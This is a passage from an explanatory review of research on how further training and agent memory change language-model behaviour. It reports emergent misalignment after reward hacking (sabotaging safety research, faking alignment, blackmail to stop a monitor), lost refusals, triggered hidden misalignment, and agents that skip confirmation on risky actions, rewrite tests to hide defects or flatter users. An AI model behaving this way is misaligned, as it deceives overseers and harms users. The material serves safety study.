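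Suppose the meaning part correctly favours "no" by 0.5 on a prompt from an old task. The teacher for a new task gave only correct answers, but always used the same phrase for "yes" and varied the phrases for "no". On prompts like this one, training on those answers has added 0.8 to the teacher's "yes" phrase and only 0.1 to the best "no" phrase. The "yes" phrase now wins by 0.2, so the model gives the wrong answer.

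Liang and colleagues prove that SFT temporarily causes such errors under these conditions, even when the classifier starts with a perfect score on the old task. RL causes none, because it rewards every correct phrase equally. In simulations of eight tasks in a row, SFT caused more forgetting than RL at every learning rate. When the teachers had no favourite phrases, the gap disappeared once the researchers averaged out the sampling noise.

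The proof assumes a classifier that starts with no preference between phrases and an RL algorithm that computes its updates exactly. Language models meet neither condition. The errors also fade if SFT continues long enough with small steps. The proof offers a plausible explanation for some forgetting in language models, but nobody has yet shown how much of it they can attribute to this cause.

### Refusals, honesty and other dispositions

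It is more serious for a retrained model to stop refusing dangerous requests than to forget some chemistry trivia. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, trained four open models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights on mathematics or programming. They measured 15 aspects of the models' behaviour before and after this training, including refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness, flattery of users, social bias and acceptance of shutdown.

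SFT changed these scores by 4.96 percentage points on average and RL by 1.53. Of the 60 scores (15 aspects for each of four models), the group classed 18 as shifted after SFT and 3 after RL, using a margin of five points. The largest changes under SFT were in safety and in what the group calls controllability, which includes accepting correction and seeking power. Changes in individual scores ranged from −26 to +18 points. Scores improved about as often as they worsened, so an overall average would have hidden most of the drift.

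Early stopping looks less promising here than it did in the card game, because much of the drift had happened by the time the models learned their task. One model's score for following instructions had fallen 7.4 points by the first check and 11.8 by the end. Some scores recovered partway, even though the model's internal activity kept moving away from where it had started.

A more direct remedy is to add a penalty to SFT for moving away from the original model, measured by KL divergence. In two of the models, the strongest penalty cut the average drift from 4.68 to 2.29 points. But the penalty discourages good changes as well as bad ones, so it also undid some improvements. Many of these tests, including those on shutdown and power, record a model's stated preferences, and a model that acts through software tools could behave differently.

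### Choosing which examples to train on

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, asked whether some training examples do more damage than others. An example's gradient is the direction in which it pushes the model's weights, and the gradient's length, or norm, measures how hard it pushes. The norm is large when the model's own answer would be very different from the given one. Many of the examples with a large norm were harmless questions with very short answers, to which the model would have replied at length. This fits the idea that the style of the answers causes some of the damage.

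Their method works on one batch of examples at a time:

1. Compute the loss of every example and drop those more than one standard deviation from the average.
2. Compute the gradient norm of each remaining example.
3. Find the median norm and train only on the examples closest to it, up to a fifth of the original batch.

They trained three models on four datasets in a row (general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension) and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests. These are the percentages, averaged over the four stages:

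| Model | All examples | Random sample | KL penalty | Selected examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7 | 31.1 | 33.5 | 10.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2 | 31.9 | 43.6 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6 | 11.8 | 17.8 | 6.0 |

Training on less data also causes less damage, so the important comparison is with the random sample. Selection did much better than the random sample. Average task performance improved on the two Qwen models and was unchanged on Llama, but selection needed 51% more computation. Picking the examples with the smallest norms made the models safer still but lowered task scores by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

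The KL penalty barely helped here, but it halved the drift in the experiments of Elcock and colleagues. The two groups used different datasets, training methods and measures, and a penalty that works for the average of many scores may do little for refusals. Developers can't yet assume that either remedy will work on another model without testing it.

### When the checker is wrong

RL has done well so far, but the rewards in these experiments were hard to cheat. The tests for programming tasks often have gaps. For example, a program may pass if it exits before the tests run, and RL will reinforce this early exit as readily as a correct solution.

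In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) used RL to train models on programming tasks on which they could cheat. The models learned to cheat, and then also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be aligned, though the training had never rewarded any of this. Researchers call such broad misbehaviour after narrow training emergent misalignment. In an earlier example, a model gave harmful advice on unrelated subjects after SFT on insecure code. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) suggests that the misbehaviour may spread because the model learns a general habit of pursuing whatever it can get the checker to reward.

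Inoculation prompting was the most reliable remedy that MacDiarmid and colleagues tried. It involves telling the model in the training prompt that cheating is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to cheat, but it doesn't go on to misbehave elsewhere. The usual explanation is that cheating strengthens a tendency to defy the developer unless the developer has allowed it, in which case the model is following instructions.

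In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the experiment on an open Llama model with 70 billion weights. They gave 103 programming problems incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail. The prompt hinted at two ways to cheat: exiting early and copying the expected outputs into the program. After training the model, they put it in situations where it could blackmail someone to stop the introduction of a monitoring system, or invent a legal violation by a colleague to expand its own role. An automated auditor looked for other kinds of misbehaviour.

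Misalignment rose as the models learned to cheat, but not in runs where they never did. With an inoculation prompt, it stayed at about the level of models that never cheated. This confirms the main result of MacDiarmid and colleagues on a model anyone can download. It is less certain that inoculation prompts help, because another replication, by Golechha and colleagues (2026), found no measurable benefit.

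An inoculation prompt works only if the developer controls the later training. Jose and Stastny therefore tried to teach the model the same idea in advance by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described cheating as a useful way to find flaws in tests. The model took up this view, defended it in debates and rated its own cheating more favourably. Yet after RL it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs compared with 0.25 to 0.36.

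The documents did have an effect when they linked cheating to particular ethical positions. The model adopted those positions once it had learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can create a new association but do not easily override an old one, such as the link between cheating and being bad. This is worrying for anyone testing a model before release, because the model gave all the right answers about its beliefs and still generalised the wrong way from later training.

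Remedies that seem to work need testing in many contexts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind contextual triggers. If so, a model could behave well on every test prompt that lacks the trigger.

### Rewarding one policy out of several

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a model in which reinforcement learning on one set of prompts ruins performance on another. They first used supervised fine-tuning to teach a 1-billion-parameter model two characters. "Alice" answers multiple-choice questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and "Bob" does the opposite. The same questions appear under both labels. After fine-tuning, the model played each character about half the time.

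They then ran RL on questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63% under label A and fell from 40% to zero under label B. The model could still answer the questions, but RL had made it answer as Alice every time.

If the model plays character i with probability wᵢ and that character earns an average reward of rᵢ in training, the overall reward is Σ wᵢrᵢ. RL raises this reward by shifting probability to the characters with the highest rᵢ. The formula doesn't include what those characters do on other prompts.

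RL's preference for nearby solutions does not protect against this. Always playing Alice is the closest policy that succeeds under label A, with a KL(new ‖ old) of about log 2, the same modest distance as in the arithmetic example. Teaching Bob to answer questions labelled A would move the model further from its starting point. The reverse divergence, KL(old ‖ new), would give some warning because it grows without limit as Bob's probability approaches zero.

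In another version the labels were years, and each character answered questions up to a certain year and refused later ones. RL on questions from 2025 and then from 2026 got the model to answer questions from those years, but accuracy for 2027 stayed at zero. A developer who retrained such a model every year on recent data would always be one year behind. The researchers built this failure in on purpose and stress that the setting is artificial, so the experiment shows that the failure is possible, but not whether ordinary training ever produces it.

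### From small open models to leading ones

Most of these models have between 1 and 11 billion weights and are far less capable than the leading systems. The experiments are good evidence that certain things can happen, such as drift in refusals after harmless training, but poor evidence of how often they happen in a leading model, because the rates varied so much even among small ones. In the study by Elcock and colleagues, all three scores that shifted under RL belonged to the largest of the four models. The researchers attribute this to that model's unusual starting scores, but with four models it is hard to rule out an effect of size.

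The length of training also matters. Jose and Stastny's RL runs lasted 24 steps. A leading developer trains for much longer and on many kinds of task, so small changes in the model could add up, or the variety of tasks could limit them. Their tests also made cheating the only way to earn the reward and included hints on how to cheat. This is a sensible way to study the effects of cheating, but it can't show how often a model would start cheating on its own. The results of MacDiarmid and colleagues are stronger evidence on this point because they concern the kind of RL developers use in production.

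Experiments on small models may also understate the risk that a model behaves differently in tests than in real use. Barzdukas and colleagues had to write "Distribution: A" at the top of the prompt for their model to treat two sets of questions differently. Leading models can often tell a test from real use without any label, so they have more opportunity to behave differently.

In all of these experiments, the correct answers or the checker came from outside the model. A system that meets a new kind of problem after release often has neither, so some researchers have tried letting the model reward its own answers.

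## Experiments on language models that reward their own answers

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) trains a language model on new questions by rewarding answers that agree with one another. It needs no labels for the questions, as in unsupervised learning, but updates the model's weights with ordinary RL.

### Reward by majority vote

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, applied the method to mathematics and science questions. It works like this:

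1. Sample 64 responses to a question from the current model.
2. Extract the final answer from each response and take the most common one as the label.
3. Give a reward of 1 to responses that match the label and 0 to the rest.
4. Update the weights with GRPO, using 32 of the 64 responses.
5. Go through all the questions again, with the updated model casting the votes.

The researchers trained and tested each model on the same questions, but the training never used the correct answers. These are the percentages correct for two of the models:

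| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before | after | Llama-3.1-8B, before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (hard school competition) | 12.9 | 40.2 | 4.6 | 10.0 |
| AMC (easier school competition) | 35.6 | 68.1 | 23.3 | 32.3 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 46.7 | 83.4 | 48.6 | 63.7 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.1 | 27.7 | 30.8 | 34.1 |

The Qwen model's average rose from 31.1 to 54.9, a relative gain of 76%. Training on one test also raised its scores on the others. On MATH-500, it learned almost as well as it did with RL using the correct answers.

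Some of the gain may come from learning to write shorter answers rather than from better mathematics. A smaller Qwen model solved 26% of the easiest MATH-500 problems before training and 71% afterwards, while its average response shrank from about 2,300 tokens (fragments of text) to about 600. The software cut responses off at 3,072 tokens, so the model had probably learned, among other things, to finish its answers within that limit.

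At the start of training on AIME, the majority label was right for only 37% of problems, yet 92% of the individual rewards were right. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". Suppose the correct answer is 12, and the 64 responses consist of ten 7s, two 12s and 52 other wrong numbers, none as common as 7. The vote picks 7. The 52 other wrong answers correctly get a reward of 0, so 81% of the rewards are right. This is less reassuring than it seems, because training reinforces only the 7s, and the two correct answers also get a reward of 0.

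### When the majority is wrong

Suppose a model is trained on two questions, each with two possible answers, and each response is rewarded if it matches the model's majority answer. The model answers the first question correctly 60% of the time and the second 40% of the time. With enough samples, the majority answer is right on the first question and wrong on the second, and about 60% of the responses to each earn a reward. Training raises accuracy to 100% on the first question and lowers it to 0% on the second. Average accuracy is 50% before and after, but the share of responses rewarded rises from about 60% to 100%.

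He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that majority reward has this effect on a single question if the majority answer stays the same and each update makes it more probable. With a KL penalty of strength β, an update that reached the optimum would multiply the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). If that factor is 2, three such updates would raise an answer's probability from 60% to 75%, then 86%, then 92%. Real updates go only part of the way to the optimum. When the group trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, with a related reward for confidence, the model's answer switched between right and wrong on only three of them.

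Taking more samples doesn't solve this. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) separates two sources of error: a small sample may miss the answer the model prefers overall, or the preferred answer may itself be wrong. In the example, increasing the number of samples from five to 65 reduces the probability of a wrong vote from 32% to about 5% on the first question, but raises it from 68% to about 95% on the second, where the right answer can win only by chance. The votes on both questions split 60 to 40, so no rule based on the votes alone can identify which question needs correcting.

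The example ignores that training on one question can change a model's answers to others. In an experiment by He and colleagues, a model was trained separately on six problems for which it mostly rewarded wrong answers, and its answers to two problems outside the training went from wrong to right. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) offers an explanation. Each update combines the effects of many questions, so labelling errors that push the weights in unrelated directions largely cancel out. Errors do more harm when they all push the same way. In the paper's experiments, wrong majority answers to unseen problems became correct about three times as often as they would through resampling alone. This kind of transfer could explain how a small Qwen model in the original experiments ended more than 20 points above its own initial majority vote on AMC.

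### Rising reward and falling accuracy

He and colleagues also trained a 1.7-billion-weight Qwen model on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, rewarding the majority answer worked as well as rewarding the correct one. Then accuracy fell while the self-assigned reward kept rising. They tuned four settings for each of five self-reward methods, and nearly every combination eventually got worse. The most stable lasted about 1,000 steps. Some failures were easy to recognise. Rewarding the probability of the whole response made responses very short, since every extra word lowers that probability. Rewarding low entropy led to repetitive text.

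In runs of 600 steps, training on 32 or 128 problems was stable, while training on 512 or more always ended in collapse. Training on 32 problems chosen because the model's majority answers were wrong still improved its scores on other tests. The group suggests that a small set changes the model only locally. The KL divergence from the original model was about twice as large with 512 problems as with 32, which fits the link between divergence and forgetting in *RL's Razor*. Adapting to a short test may therefore be fairly safe, but a product that learned from all its users' questions would train on far more problems than the stable runs did.

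A model's average score can also rise while it gets worse on some problems. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked individual problems through training. Overall, 0.7% of problems went from unsolved to solved, while 21.6% were already solvable and got worse. A Llama model with 3 billion weights got worse on 54% of the MATH-500 problems even though its average score rose. For Qwen3-4B, the figure was only 0.8%. Comparing 21.6% with 0.7% exaggerates the net harm, because a problem that improves from 60% to 100% counts as already solvable and is left out of the 0.7%. In the two-question example, this method would count one problem as degraded and none as learned.

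On problems the Llama model ended up getting wrong, the correct answer at first won about 58% of the votes, but by the last third of training it almost never won. The group's warning sign is the flip rate, the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one step to the next. It rose early in training and then dropped before accuracy did. Developers can compute the flip rate without knowing any correct answers, but it also drops when a model settles on the right ones, so a drop alone doesn't show that something has gone wrong.

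### Why one answer takes over

In the most extreme collapses, a model gives the same answer to every question. The two-question example can't produce this, because each question simply keeps its own majority. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains it with a model of N yes-or-no questions that share one parameter:

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

The probability of answering "yes" to question i is pᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(−zᵢ)). The parameter uᵢ belongs to that question alone, v is shared, and λ sets how strongly v affects each question. With three samples per vote, majority reward pushes z by an average of

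F(z) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

which is positive if "yes" is ahead and negative if "no" is. Each question supplies only 1/N of the training, but v learns from all of them, so zᵢ changes at a rate proportional to

F(zᵢ)/N + λ² × (the average of F over all questions).

Suppose half the questions start at z = 0.5 and half at −0.5, so the model gives its preferred answer 62% of the time. The pushes on v cancel. If chance then raises every z by 0.1, the "yes" questions push v up with a strength of 0.067 and the "no" questions push it down with a strength of 0.047, so v rises further and the tilt towards "yes" grows. The tilt keeps growing while the probabilities are between about 21% and 79%, and shrinks once the model is more certain.

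So the outcome depends on whether the individual questions settle before the tilt overwhelms them. Adding questions slows each one's own learning but not the shared learning. Collapse sets in at roughly

λ² N ln(F*/F(a)) = 2.6

where a is the starting distance of z from zero, F* is the largest value of F, and 2.6 comes from fitting simulations. For λ = 0.1 and a = 0.5, this gives about 510 questions, and the simulations put the threshold at 536. Doubling λ cuts the critical number to roughly a quarter. In simulated runs that collapsed, the self-assigned reward reached 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%.

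Ding then tested the mechanism on a small transformer that had to judge whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. One version ran the network twice, the second time with the two halves swapped, and subtracted the results. The subtraction cancels any shift common to all inputs, and this version never collapsed. When Ding added a shared bias back, collapse returned, and a strong enough bias caused it in nearly every run. These results are much better evidence for the mechanism than a correlation with the number of questions.

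Another intervention added a bonus for keeping "yes" and "no" balanced across each batch. The network stopped giving one answer to everything, but its accuracy still fell to chance because it split the inputs evenly between the two answers by a rule unrelated to the sums. A developer who checked only for repeated answers would have missed this failure. Measurements taken before training also underestimated the risk, as one network that should have been safe collapsed in 17 of 42 runs.

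*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) tested a pretrained language model, which Ding did not. It trained a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model to answer 64 ten-option questions with a single letter, and the model mostly settled on the same letter for all of them. A bonus for exploration could prevent this collapse, but in some runs a bonus large enough to prevent it was too small to reverse it. He and colleagues had found training stable with 128 questions, but this model collapsed with 64, so staying within 128 questions does not always prevent collapse. A model may more easily learn to prefer the same answer for every question when the whole answer is one letter.

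### Repairs

Several fixes make better use of the votes. One, by Wang and colleagues, updates the model more cautiously when the vote is close. It matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and test. However, it addresses only sampling error, so it still treats a wrong answer as reliable when that answer wins by a wide margin.

*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Huang and Li, 2026) rewards every reasonably common answer according to its share of the votes and the model's certainty. In one example, where a wrong answer gets seven votes and the correct one gets four, majority voting gives the correct answer no reward. This method gives it 0.24, plus a bonus for answers that are uncommon but that the model is confident in. Average scores rose from 41.5 with TTRL to 44.2 on one model and from 48.6 to 50.6 on another.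 *CoRE* (2026) also replaces the single most common answer with a richer measure of consensus. *TTVS* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the model rephrase each question and then pools votes across the versions, which raised Qwen3-4B's average from 54.0 to 61.5. Rephrasing should help more when the wording caused the mistake than when the model has misunderstood the subject.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) keeps the majority reward but blocks learning on the text of the final answer, so training reinforces only the reasoning before it. This prevents collapse to one shared answer in the paper's theoretical model, but it does not correct a majority answer that is wrong.

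Lin, Kuai and colleagues compared three repairs over four mathematics tests. SCOPE weights responses by the model's confidence in each reasoning step. CoVerRL trains the model to check answers as well as produce them. The group's own TTRL-Guard lowers the reward while the majority keeps changing, gives minority answers a small reward if they have enough votes, and skips some updates once a disputed vote has settled. The average scores were:

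| Model | Untrained | TTRL | CoVerRL | SCOPE | TTRL-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.3 | 24.1 | 27.6 | 29.6 | 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.3 | 42.3 | 43.3 | 42.0 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.3 | 57.6 | 58.0 | 59.5 | 59.7 |

The repairs changed the TTRL average by −0.3 to +5.5 points, and no method was best on all three models. *MS-TTRL* (2026) notes that most methods of this kind still depend on how often the model generates an answer, so they struggle with questions the model consistently gets wrong.

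Outside verification adds information that the votes don't contain. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a verifier writes a program to check each response, runs it, and gives verified responses more weight in the vote. If verified responses count double and the check is accurate, the correct answer to the second question in the example wins 80 to 60.

He and colleagues tried a weaker version on a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model judged its own solutions, which is much easier than finding them. Its judgements became less accurate around step 200 as it learned to exploit them, then recovered. The share of correct solutions rose throughout, in one model from just over 60% to over 80%. This is the most promising kind of repair, but it works only where checking an answer is easier than finding it, as in arithmetic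 and much programming but often not in medical advice.

### Effects on refusals

Nearly all of these experiments measure mathematics and reasoning, so they provide little evidence about harmful conduct. In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, however, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) measured compliance with harmful requests in five models with half a billion to 8 billion weights. TTRL on mathematics alone mostly left compliance unchanged. When they added 50 ordinary, harmless instructions to the training questions, compliance rose in all five models, by 2 to 16 percentage points, and the models gained less in mathematics.

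They attribute this to the majority reward strengthening whatever a model already does most often, which is to comply when the instructions are ordinary. The reward also suited such prompts poorly. When a response had no number to extract, the software compared only its last token with those of the other responses, and agreement on that token had little to do with quality.

A developer who monitored such a system by its own reward could see the reward rise steadily while the system's accuracy or refusals got worse. To notice this, the developer has to keep testing the system on questions with known answers and on requests it should refuse, and keep both out of the training. This is harder when a system also writes its own training tasks, as some language-model agents do.

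## Experiments on language-model agents that learn from their own experience

A language-model agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by running commands, editing files or sending messages. Many agents also keep information from one task to use in later ones, such as the user's preferences or a strategy that worked. Researchers have tested whether such agents become less safe through ordinary use, when no attacker is feeding them bad data.

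### Four parts that can change

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, divide an agent into four parts:

θ = (model, memory, tools, workflow)

"Model" here means the weights. Tools are programs the agent can call, including ones it wrote itself. The workflow is the order of steps it follows, such as drafting three answers and then picking one. After each task there is a trajectory τ, the record of what the agent observed and did, and feedback r, which may come from the environment or from the agent's assessment of its own work. An update rule f then produces the next version of the agent:

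θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

Designers choose f to maximize the total of u(τ, r) over many tasks, and u usually measures only performance. An agent that finishes more tasks but has stopped refusing dangerous ones would therefore count as improved. Shao and colleagues use the word misevolution for self-improvement that leads to unwanted or harmful results, and they looked for it in all four parts.

### Training on self-made tasks

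In a method called Absolute-Zero, one model writes and solves its own training tasks. It proposes small programming problems and earns reward for those at a level it can learn from. It also tries to solve them, and software checks its solutions by running the code. This check is more reliable than a majority vote, but every task is about programming, and none gives the model practice at refusing.

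Shao and colleagues compared Absolute-Zero models of 7 and 14 billion parameters with the models from which they were trained. The self-trained versions gave fewer safe answers to harmful requests, although their training data contained nothing openly harmful. To track this change, the group ran the training for 200 steps on two of the smaller models and tested them every ten steps with 400 harmful requests. The share of safe answers gradually fell during training.

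Some of these models were base models, which have not yet had the usual training to refuse harmful requests, so their safe answers may have been unusually easy to lose. But a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had already had this training also became less safe after it trained on planning tasks it had generated. SEAgent, an agent that operates a computer and sets itself harder exercises based on its recent failures, refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites at first, but carried out such instructions and clicked on the sites after self-training.

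### Strategies in memory

An agent can also come to refuse fewer harmful requests without any change to its weights. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder, a model with 480 billion weights, work through three rounds of ordinary software repairs and write down strategies from them. They then asked it for 160 pieces of malicious code, with and without the strategies in its context. Without the strategies, it refused 159 requests (99.4%) and fulfilled one. With them, it refused 87 (54.4%), fulfilled 33, and neither refused nor fulfilled the other 40.

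The strategies also made the prompt longer, which could by itself have weakened the refusals. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested this explanation. Their agents collected experience only from harmless tasks and then received harmful ones. In a control condition, the researchers replaced the retrieved experience with extra detail in the system instructions, keeping the prompt the same length. These are the percentages of harmful web tasks that the agents carried out:

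| Model | No experience | Retrieved experience | Extra instructions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The longer instructions made little difference, so the content of the experience caused most of the increase. Retrieving more entries at a time made GPT-4o even less safe, even though each entry was harmless.

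Zhao and colleagues read the cases in which experience had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In most of them, the stored entry described how to do something, and the agent did it in a setting where it should have stopped. For example, lighting a flame is fine in one household task but dangerous in another. In the remaining cases, the experience had only corrected the format of the agent's output, which let it complete a harmful task it used to fail. Such cases made up 0 to 17% of the web cases and 18 to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model. This part of the increase in unsafe responses comes from greater competence rather than reduced caution, a difference that a safety score doesn't show.

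### An agent that learned to give refunds

An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent that stored its past conversations along with the customers' ratings and looked up relevant ones before it replied. The simulation ran for 100 rounds, with ten test queries after every ten rounds. The agent's behaviour was stable at first, then suddenly got much worse at round 60. The logs showed that, between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted a refund to a customer with an unreasonable request and received a high rating. It inferred that refunds bring high ratings and began offering them to customers who had not asked.

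This is reward hacking without any training. The rating is a proxy for good service, and the agent learned an easy way to raise it from its own records. The decline was abrupt, unlike the slow drift under self-training, because a single recorded success can change what the agent does in every similar conversation. But this was one simulation with only ten test queries, so each changed answer moves the score by ten percentage points.

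A larger test used 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. The researchers wrote the histories by hand so that a shortcut had earned good feedback in the past but was wrong in the current case. In one case, the history favoured reassuring patients, and an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro told a user who had been shot to try deep breathing. The unsafe rate averaged 71.8% across the models, and was zero without memory. GPT-5 did best and Gemini 2.5 Pro worst. Because every history favoured the mistake, these figures measure how readily models follow a misleading history, and can't show how often real use would produce one.

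### Tools and workflows

Changes to an agent's workflow can weaken its refusals, and this is easy to miss. Shao and colleagues used AFlow, a program that searches for the workflow with the best results on programming problems. The search started with a workflow that wrote an answer in a single step and ended with one that made three independent attempts and combined them into a final answer. The refusal rate for malicious code requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the share of requests fulfilled rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

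Nothing about three attempts and a selection looks dangerous. But the last step tended to prefer the most detailed answer, and working malware is more detailed than a refusal. As a rough check, suppose each attempt refuses with probability 0.363, independently of the others, and the last step takes any answer that isn't a refusal. The system then refuses only if all three attempts do:

0.363³ ≈ 0.048

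That is close to the measured 5.6%, though the match may be partly luck because attempts at the same request are not really independent. The calculation still shows how a harmless-looking step can remove most of a model's refusals.

To test tool reuse, the group gave agents 25 pairs of related tasks. In one pair, the agent first wrote a tool to unpack an archive, then used it on an archive that might contain a path leading outside the intended folder. Averaged over eight models, agents handled 65.5% of the second tasks unsafely. Some failures came from a weakness in the tool, and others from the agent skipping a check while using a sound tool. Models also write insecure code from scratch, so reuse may not explain all of these failures.

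### The memory trap

In the refund experiment, a customer had at least rewarded the wrong behaviour. Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, removed even that. In their experiments nobody asks for or rewards anything harmful, and the procedure has three parts:

1. In a formation session, the agent does a small chore, such as deleting an old to-do file. When it asks for confirmation, the user replies with something like "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent finishes the chore and writes a note for future sessions.
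2. In a fresh session, the agent starts with that note and receives a task with much higher stakes. In a variant, it starts with the full transcript of the first session instead.
3. The same agent does the same task with no memory.

The weights are the same throughout, so any difference between the second and third parts comes from the memory. A model judge gave the chores a median stakes rating of 2 out of 10 and the later tasks a median of 9.

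In one task, a user asks the agent to apply a month-end payment configuration. Inspecting the configuration shows that it would send about $1.2 million to an unfamiliar account. Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked the user about the account in all ten runs. When its memory contained a note from an earlier deletion of benchmark results, it applied the configuration in all ten runs, even though the agents had a standing instruction to be careful with irreversible actions.

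Across all the high-stakes tasks, notes raised the share of episodes in which Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted unsafely from below 1% without memory to between 35 and 81%, depending on the model and the kind of task. The next table shows the percentage of episodes with an unsafe action for five Claude models on the 200 tasks where the agent should have asked the user, averaged over coding and everyday tasks.

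| Model | No memory | Transcript | Note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5 | 33.4 | 80.1 |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.5 | 17.0 | 53.5 |
| Sonnet 5 | 8.2 | 11.4 | 38.7 |
| Opus 4.8 | 1.3 | 15.7 | 15.7 |
| Fable 5 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 4.9 |

The chores all involved coding, but the notes did about as much damage in everyday tasks, such as cancelling a care visit. The user had asked for fewer interruptions, but the agents became less careful in general, and the notes made them skip even checks that they could have run without disturbing anybody.

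### Writing too broadly and reading too broadly

An agent can make a mistake when it writes a note about a session or when it later reads that note. It has written too broadly if the note, as worded, covers situations where the session's lesson doesn't apply. It has read too broadly if it acts on the note in a situation the note doesn't cover.

Suppose an agent should act without asking first only on clean-up tasks, which make up one task in ten. The note "for clean-ups, don't ask" does no harm if the agent follows it exactly. But if the agent writes only "don't ask" and follows that exactly, it will wrongly act without asking on the other 90% of its tasks.

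Most notes left out the limits in the user's instructions. Depending on the Claude model, 69 to 94% of the notes stated a standing rule, such as "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". Another model compared 599 notes with the user's instructions and rated 93% of the notes as broader than the instructions.

The evidence suggests that writing narrower notes would not be enough to keep agents safe. Notes that the judge rated as fairly narrow still led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 wrote standing rules in only 15% of its notes and still acted less safely when it had those notes. Transcripts isolate the effect of reading, because they record exactly what happened and any error must come from how the agent interprets them. When Sonnet 4.6 had to apply a batch of reviewed decisions, one of them harmful, it acted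 unsafely about 83% of the time with either a note or a transcript. On single decisions, notes led to far more unsafe actions than transcripts did. Reviewing an agent's notes for dangerous wording would therefore miss much of the problem.

### Kindness, criticism and failing tests

Liang and colleagues found the same pattern in judgements of people's work. Some simulated users described a painful event and asked for kindness, while others described how uncritical feedback had let them down. The agents wrote notes about what the users said, and each user then presented a piece of work in a new session.

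After the requests for kindness, agents praised weaker work. Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's poem to a better one in 55% of pairs, up from 21%, and missed 29% of the errors in the user's mathematics, up from 22%. After the complaints about soft feedback, agents found faults that weren't there. Opus 4.7 claimed flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, compared with about 1% without memory. The second effect was more consistent, with all five Claude models giving lower grades to good proofs and judging the user's stronger poems less favorably.

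The third setting concerned software tests. In the formation sessions, the program was correct and read-only but its test was out of date, so the agent was right to update the test. After ten such sessions, the agent received a correct test and a broken program, for example one that gave an unknown user the right to delete files. The agent should have left the failing test alone and reported the problem. In 77 to 82% of episodes with notes, up from 3 to 12%, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.7 instead changed the test so that it no longer caught the defect. Most of the altered tests now required the faulty result, so fixing the defect later would make them fail.

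The group also used ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Notes from the same test repairs raised the cheating rate of Opus 4.8 from 29% to 74%, but raised that of the older Sonnet 4.6 by only four percentage points, which suggests that greater ability does not by itself prevent this effect.

Fable 5, the strongest Claude model in the comparison, seems to be a partial exception. It showed much less of the riskiest kind of overgeneralisation than the other models. Notes raised its unsafe actions to only 5%, its hidden defects from 0 to 5% and its cheating on ImpossibleBench from 18% to 19%. But a safety filter ended 39% of its sessions with notes in the broken-program test, and the researchers counted those sessions as safe. They also counted ImpossibleBench runs that reached the message limit as not cheating.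 Among the runs that finished, Fable 5's cheating rate rose from 22% to 34%. After the complaints about soft feedback, it also claimed flaws in 54% of sound arguments.

### How far the experiments can be trusted

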